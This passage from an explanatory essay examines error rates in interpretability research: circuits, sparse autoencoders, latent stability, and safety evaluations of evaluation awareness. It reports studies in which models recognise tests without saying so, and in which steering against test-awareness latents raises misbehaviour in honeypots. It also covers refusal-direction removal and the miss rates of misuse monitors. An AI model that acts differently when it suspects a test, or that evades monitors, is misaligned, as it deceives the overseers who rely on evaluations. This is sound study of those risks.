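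Another of their experiments is more relevant to published work, where researchers often run a circuit on a fixed batch of prompts and check whether its score exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues applied this method to 855 false claims about Pythia networks, each stating that a circuit with one head fewer would be enough.

| How the claim was checked | All false claims that passed | False by at most two percentage points |
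|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts | 12% | 38% |
| 2,000 prompts | 3.1% | 15% |
| He and colleagues' sequential test | 0.1% | not given separately |

When the score came from the search itself, 151 of the 855 false claims (18%) passed. That 18% is an estimate of α. Many of the errors are minor, since a circuit with a success rate of 89% is hardly different from one with 91%. But the same kind of error could lead a paper to say wrongly that a task needs "only one head".

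### Autoencoders on networks with random weights

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how well a language model can describe its latents. The language model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a short description. It then uses only this description to predict where the latent is active in other texts. A latent gets a high score if the predictions are accurate.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues calculated such scores for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the activations of the normal models and of several random versions. In one version, they replaced each set of weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they used the weights from before training. As a control, they gave a trained model new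 random noise in place of each word, even when a word was repeated.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random versions differed more in the smallest models, where the trained versions scored higher.

The descriptions that scored high on random networks may still be correct. A latent from a random network can fit its description perfectly, as in the earlier example of a latent for the word "wonderful", and only the claim that the network learned it during training would be false. The experiment shows that a high score is poor evidence that a network learned a latent during training, but it doesn't measure how often that claim is false for latents in a trained network.

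Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Latents from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words at every layer. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features. They reject the conclusion that autoencoders on trained models find nothing meaningful. They also cite earlier work on a one-layer language model and on models of board games, in which trained models did clearly better than random ones.

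### Random autoencoders on trained networks

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder gives each latent a direction in the activations. The paper compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the first, the directions were random and never changed. In the second, the directions could change but had to stay close to their random starting points. In the third, the encoder weights were random and fixed, so training could adjust only each latent's activation threshold and direction.

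According to the abstract, these baselines score close to trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. Each comparison uses the baseline that did best on that measure. The table gives the results for one autoencoder design on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

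| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Fixed random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

No baseline matches the trained autoencoder on everything. The one that matches it on editing is only partly random, because its encoder is fully trained and its directions can move up to 37 degrees from where they start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent with this restriction has practically no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature. But moving 37 degrees can give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting one. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these latents could learn a lot about a feature without matching it exactly.

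Across all the models, layers and designs, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Sorić's bound for these results is 2.3% and 2.6% respectively, although many of the comparisons share the same trained autoencoders. Training therefore improves results on these measures, but often only slightly.

The probing result shows how much a large search can contribute to a score. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will be related to a concept even if their directions are random. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, so the fixed random directions achieve about 87% of the trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing. This is only partly luck, because the language model is trained and even a random direction picks up some of the information in its activations.

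A test lowers the share of false findings only if real features pass it more often than false ones. By the formula from Pauker, passing a test multiplies the odds that a finding is real by power/α. Suppose 90% of real features and 87% of false ones passed an interpretability test. If 30% of the latents were real before the test, 30.7% of those that passed would be real. If 95% were real before, about 95% of those that passed would be real. The published figures are average scores, not pass rates, but the same reasoning applies. A test that gives trained and random latents nearly equal scores leaves the share of false findings about where it was, whether high or low. Korznikov and colleagues accordingly describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

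A better test can separate selected latents from controls. In the earlier study of small Pythia models, removing a latent had the predicted effect for 45% of the selected latents but only 0.5% of the controls. If power were 45% and α were 0.5%, passing the test would multiply the odds that a finding is true by 90.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. They trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, despite reconstructing about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%,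 while another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

The 7 to 9% is the share of true features that the autoencoders found, so it is closer to statistical power than to a false discovery rate. The test had as many latents as features, so most latents probably matched no feature. But almost all the recovered features were among the most common. If they were exactly the most common 7 to 9%, they would account for 50 to 59% of all feature activations. For TopK, the figure would be about 99%. A researcher who studied only frequently active latents might therefore have a much lower error rate than one who picked latents at random.

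The artificial features were also independent of each other, unlike the concepts in real text. TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations, where its random baselines again came close to the trained version. So the numbers show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, but they can't be used as an error rate for published latents.

### Latents that do not reappear

Another way to check a latent is to train the autoencoder again and see whether the latent reappears. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights were both matched to the same latent in the second autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 latents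 for Pythia-160M and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one.

Latents without a match were often interpretable, so it would be wrong to conclude that 70% of the Llama latents are false. One latent in a Pythia autoencoder responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a score of 0.865, although its partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. The description can be correct for this latent regardless of what another autoencoder learns. The missing matches do cast doubt on the claim that an autoencoder gives a complete list of the features a model really uses. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an autoencoder's latents as one useful way to divide up the activations.

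Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This is much higher than 42%, but they used a different model with half as many latents, and compared only the decoder directions. Most latents reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. The latents that hardly ever reappeared were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing them made little difference to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

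The unstable latents still covered much the same part of the activation space in each run. Arrows pointing north and east can describe any position on a map, and so can arrows pointing northeast and southeast. If one autoencoder learns the first pair and another learns the second, they share no arrows but describe the same map. A latent that fails to reappear may be an arbitrary direction within a real structure rather than noise.

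Some researchers think the instability is largely avoidable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, paired the latents of TopK autoencoders and found an average similarity of about 0.80 on language models. In a small artificial test with 16 features, TopK's similarity to the true features was 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard design. The 0.80 average isn't directly comparable with a share of matched latents. For example, if matched latents had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.40, an average of 0.80 would mean that 73% matched.

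Song and colleagues support their view with a theorem. If each activation is an exact combination of at most k features, and different combinations always give different activations, then a suitable set of examples determines the features uniquely, apart from their order and scale. But the number of examples in that set is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features, which is 940,800 for 16 features with k = 3 and more than 10^200 for 32,768 features with k = 32. Their artificial test worked with 50,000 examples, so a much smaller set can be enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover autoencoders of the usual size.

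The evidence on which design is most stable also conflicts. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than an older design did. A stable latent can also be mislabeled. Even if a latent for the word "wonderful" reappeared in every run, a paper that called it a sentiment feature would be wrong.

### Circuits that change with the data or the settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied the same question for circuits. They applied a fast method, which estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, to three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 20 connections each and an overlap of 0.56 share about 14.

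| What changed | Average overlap | Prompts on which the circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Random resample of the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Overlap was lowest with resampling, probably because a resample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats some of the rest. The circuits agreed fairly well on the new prompts, which are closer to an ordinary replication.

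Changing the settings sometimes had a much larger effect. On the greater-than task in one Llama model, two sets of settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that had only three in common. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was obviously better. For IOI, circuits of nine and six connections had just one in common. But the IOI circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of the prompts, so they were poor explanations, and their small overlap is weak evidence about how much accurate circuits would differ.

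Méloux and colleagues also measured the exact effect of each connection and found that its standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. They see this variation as a fundamental source of instability. With 100 independent prompts, though, the average effect would have a standard error of about 5% of the mean. The cut-off seems to matter more, because a connection just above it can drop out after a tiny change in its score. The fast methods add further noise, with standard deviations often larger than the mean.

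The paper distinguishes instability from non-identifiability, since better estimates could reduce the instability but would not settle which of several equally good circuits is correct. The overlap measure counts every connection equally, so a low score may hide a stable core like the one Makou and colleagues found. The results are a good reason to distrust claims about the exact list of connections, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the main components matter.

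### Replications in other models

Some well-known findings have held up in new models. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in its activations. In a replication, He and colleagues tested this in five models that originally refused 65 to 91% of harmful requests. After they removed one direction, found separately for each model, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 requests. Adding such a direction made the models refuse 94.5 to 99.8% of harmless requests. This is strong evidence that the effect replicates, although it doesn't rule out that other directions would also work.

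Evidence for induction circuits also comes from ordinary text, not just the artificial sequences that researchers often use to find them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a circuit of four attention heads in the model OLMoE. On ordinary web text, removing these heads reduced correct continuations of repeated sequences 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. The effect was in the same direction in Pythia 410M.

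Whether results for IOI hold across models depends on what counts as the same finding. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that different model families use different main attention patterns for tasks such as IOI and greater-than. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) instead looked for a small set of directions in six models, including three sizes of GPT-2 and models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Changing the activations along these directions reversed the answer in every model. Activity along them was also more similar between models than chance would explain, with the strongest correlation averaging 0.65, compared with 0.29 after shuffling the prompts.

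Circuits can differ even when the training recipe is the same. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia-160M, which differed only in the random seed and were all 91 to 99% accurate on IOI. Two runs needed only one head to carry the answer, four needed two heads, and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five. In one run, the best single head's success rate fell from 93% to 29% during training, while the model's accuracy stayed above 94%.

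If a researcher finds an important head in one network but not in another, both results can be correct. The failed replication is evidence against a general claim about how language models do IOI, but not against the original claim about the first network. To check that claim, a researcher has to test the first network again on new prompts.

### Combining the results into one false share

These percentages are shares of different things, so we can't combine them to estimate how much of the literature is wrong.

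| Result | Share of what | Closest quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12, Shi and colleagues | Strict tests that four published circuits failed | Rate of flaws, including trivial ones |
| 12%, He and colleagues | False claims that passed a check on 100 prompts | α, or V/m0 |
| 7–9%, Korznikov and colleagues | Known features that three autoencoder designs recovered | Power, or S/(m − m0) |
| 30%, Paulo and Belrose | Latents with a match in a second autoencoder | Stability of latents |
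| 0.56, Méloux and colleagues | Connections common to two circuits | Stability of circuits |

None of the shares in the table is V/R, the share of false findings, because none has the number of claims that passed as its denominator. Even with good estimates of α and power, V/R would still depend on m0 and on what researchers choose to publish.

Of the evidence here, the four circuits that Shi and colleagues took from trained models come closest to a sample of published findings. All four did better than random circuits of the same size. Even if they were a random sample, the failure rate among all published circuits could still be up to 53%, at 95% confidence. All four also failed at least one strict test, which by the same calculation would mean that at least 47% of published circuits are not ideal. But the sample was not random. Shi and colleagues chose circuits that other researchers already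 used as benchmarks, and less famous circuits could easily be worse.

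## Safety findings about deception and awareness of being tested

Before releasing a language model, developers put it in situations where it could lie, sabotage work or blackmail someone. Good results are less reassuring if the model recognized that it was being tested, because it might behave worse in real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so some researchers have looked for signs of this awareness in the model's internal features. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes one such search in detail.

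### A search through more than a million latents

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared a version from early in post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) with the final one. For several sets of prompts, it ranked the autoencoder's latents by how much their average activity had risen between the two versions. Four of these sets tempt the model to misbehave. The top ten latents for these four sets included ones Anthropic labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Anthropic concluded that, after training, the model internally represented the tests more strongly as artificial.

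Anthropic does not give the size of the autoencoder, but one latent is numbered 1,016,802, so there were probably more than a million latents. Sorić's bound also requires the significance level α and the number of latents that passed a test. Anthropic had neither because it examined the top-ranked latents.

Even with those numbers, we would learn little from the bound, because additional training probably changes almost every latent's average activity at least slightly. The result was interesting because several latents near the top had related themes. We would need to know how common such themes are among the latents active on these prompts to judge how surprising that is.

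The synthetic honeypots are one set of prompts, made up of artificial scenarios in which the model could, for example, delete evidence against itself. Two of the four highlighted latents were in the top ten for this set. If 1% of the active latents had a suitable theme, a random ten would include two or more of them only 0.4% of the time. If 10% did, this would happen 26% of the time. A fairly high share is plausible because the scenarios really are artificial.

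The team also had some freedom in choosing which latents to highlight. The four it chose filled 10 of the 40 places on the four lists. A latent for sexual roleplay appeared on three lists and ranked first on one, but the team did not count it as a sign of evaluation awareness. Latents for computer code and document formatting filled other places.

Two comparisons support the team's interpretation. Latents barely changed on ordinary documents, and on random chat questions the largest increases were in latents for chat formatting, so the rise in latents for fake content wasn't a general effect of training. For the honeypots, Anthropic also measured activity on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the increase.

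### What the random latents rule out

Anthropic then steered the final model against 14 directions in its activations. These were the four highlighted latents, six more that the team found by less systematic methods, and four directions calculated from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in over 80% of the 100 honeypot scenarios and never misbehaved. Steering against any of the 14 directions made it mention the test less often. Some directions also caused misbehaviour, usually in 1–5% of scenarios and at most 8–9%. As a control, Anthropic steered against ten random latents at the same strength. This caused a smaller drop in mentions of the test and no misbehaviour.

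The null hypothesis is now that steering against a chosen latent has no more effect than steering against a random one, which fits a claim about behaviour much better. The relevant search size also falls from over a million to 14, provided that Anthropic reported every direction it tried, because it chose the directions by their activations and labels rather than by how much misbehaviour they caused.

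Ten controls can't support a strong conclusion about any single latent. If a latent has a larger effect than all ten, its p-value by the formula for randomized networks is 1/11, or 0.09. A Bonferroni correction for 14 directions would require at least 279 random latents. The evidence is stronger for the chosen latents as a group. For example, if five of the ten chosen latents caused some misbehaviour and none of the random ones did, the probability of that split by chance would be 1.6%. The controls are also a poor match for the four directions from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not scale those directions to the same strength.

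The honeypot results don't come from clearly fresh data. Anthropic had used honeypot prompts in the ranking, and it adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effects without making the model incoherent. Its other tests are therefore important:

- **Research sabotage.** Misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50 prompts.
- **Financial crimes.** Misbehaviour stayed at zero.
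- **Automated audits.** In 50 scenarios run by another AI model, at least two directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects were well outside the range for random latents.

The audits are the best evidence that the effect extends beyond the honeypots. One of the two directions was the "fake or suspicious content" latent, which had also come first in the honeypot ranking.

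Steering with random latents rules out the explanation that any push of this size makes the model misbehave, but it doesn't show that the chosen latents represent evaluation awareness. The "fake or suspicious content" latent also makes the model more likely to produce the word "fraud". Many of the scenarios involve something like fraud, such as deleting audit files, so steering against this latent might make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing instead of worse at noticing a test. Anthropic could not rule out that its directions mix evaluation awareness with good behaviour, though it thought this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the latents seemed to be about ethics. A more informative control would be to steer against latents that represent wrongdoing but have no connection with tests.

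The latents also seem to explain little of the model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic collected 1,000 unsteered responses to the honeypots from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents' activity predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly.

Others have repeated the finding in a stronger form. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the tests. Anthropic found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, and suspected that recognizing a test simply made the model pay more attention to its ethical principles. The essay also gives the model's rate of misalignment after steering as roughly 8%, which was the highest result among the 14 directions. If every direction had a true rate of 3% and the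 results were independent, the highest of the 14 would still average about 6%. The maximum is useful for a worst-case assessment, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a web page summarizing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering this later model against evaluation awareness made it cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The increase in Sonnet 4.5's audits was also mostly in compliance with harmful instructions.

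### Latents for harmful intent on new data

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether latents could detect harmful requests in a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, instructions meant to get around a model's refusals. The test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. The researchers also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking the model only to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

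A single latent performed poorly even on the training data. A classifier with about 20 latents was nearly perfect on new prompts from the original sources, but clearly worse on the other sources and new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect on both. If the team had tested only on a random split of its original prompts, the 20 latents would have looked like a reliable detector.

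One of the best latents in an early version of the experiment responded to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful one contained only instructions, so the latent did correlate with harmlessness. That correlation would have passed any test for chance, but a label such as "harmless request" would have been false. The researchers found the problem by reading the texts that activated the latent, and then removed such differences from the data. Removing them also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut.

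Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed that the experiment shows a limitation of sparse autoencoders. He argued that even if an autoencoder separated a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a classifier using a few of them might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so the gap still counts against autoencoders. The experiment is good evidence against using a few latents as a harm detector, but weaker evidence on whether those latents represent something real in the model.

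Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, also found that linear probes beat autoencoder latents at detecting deceptive behaviour. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary probes again did better than latents at detecting whether a model recognizes that it can answer a question, at least on data similar to the training data.

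### Translating activations into text

Anthropic has since developed a method that doesn't rely on a fixed list of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

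*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter about safety research, reports measured rates of evaluation awareness above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 4% on control data from ordinary use. With this 4% as an estimate of α, Sorić's bound can be calculated for the cases that the method flags. If it flags 5% of the cases in an evaluation, the bound is (1/0.05 − 1) · 0.04/0.96, or 79%, so most of the flags could be false. If it flags 20%, the bound is 17%. The true α may be below 4%, because a model could sometimes suspect a test during ordinary use, and flags in those cases would be correct.

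The result for the whole set of evaluations is less easily explained by chance. If each evaluation had 100 independent cases and a true rate of 4%, about three of the 16 would exceed 5% by chance, but ten did. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

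### When a false discovery is costly

A false discovery does little harm when researchers use it only to decide what to examine next. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a system that searched training transcripts for unusually high activity in certain latents. In one transcript, a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. Even if the label is wrong, a person can read the transcript and see what the model did, so a bad latent wastes only the time spent reading irrelevant transcripts.

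A false discovery can do more harm in a release decision. Suppose a team steers against a latent labelled "evaluation awareness" and the model continues to behave well. This is evidence that the good behaviour doesn't depend on recognizing the test, but only if the label is right. Otherwise the model may still recognize the test, and the team has learned almost nothing. Anthropic, for example, took the absence of misbehaviour on financial crimes and the small effects on research sabotage as positive signs that Sonnet 4.5 was genuinely fairly aligned, but these results could also mean that steering failed to remove the model's awareness of those tests.

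How much a monitor's false positives matter depends on what happens after a flag. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that asks Claude to assess each conversation for misuse. It isn't an interpretability tool, but the paper reports the two rates needed to judge any monitor. The monitor detects 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

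If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor with these rates flags 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. About 93% of the flags are false. This can be acceptable when people review the flags, because they have to check only about 1% of all conversations, but it would be unacceptable if each flag automatically closed a user's account.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team viewed its own tools on December 3, 2026. The team had shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but the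 team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

That seems a reasonable way to use a tool with uncertain error rates, though a second monitor helps only if it catches cases the first one misses. If two monitors each miss 22% of harmful cases, together they miss about 5% if their errors are independent, but 22% if they miss the same cases. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute the day before Lindsey's statement, also warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

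### Features that the search missed

Sorić's ratio counts only false discoveries, so we can learn almost nothing from it about what a search missed. In the example with a million conversations, a monitor that detected only 50% of the harmful ones would miss 500 instead of 220, but the share of flags that were false would rise only from 93% to 95%.

Missed features matter when a team treats an empty search as good news. Anthropic compared the two versions of Sonnet 4.5 and found no latents related to deception or secrecy among those that changed. Sorić's ratio is undefined here because there were no discoveries to divide by. Anthropic cautioned that the absence of evidence did not rule out strategic deception.

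Such a search could miss a deception feature in several ways. A latent that is active on only a few words has a low average, so it might not reach the top ten. A latent that was already strongly active in the early version might not rise any further. The autoencoder might also have no latent for deception, since autoencoders can miss most of the features that researchers plant in artificial data. Smith and colleagues found evidence that their own autoencoders missed information. A linear probe trained on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations detected harmful intent less well on new data than a probe trained on the original activations.

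The same problem affects estimates of how often a model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness* estimates from Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model recognizes the test in about 29% of audit scenarios, and suggests that its behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable signal. But if the method detects only 60% of the cases in which the model recognizes a test, and wrongly flags 4% of the others, the true rate would be about 45%. The model would then recognize the test in about a quarter of the unflagged scenarios. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.
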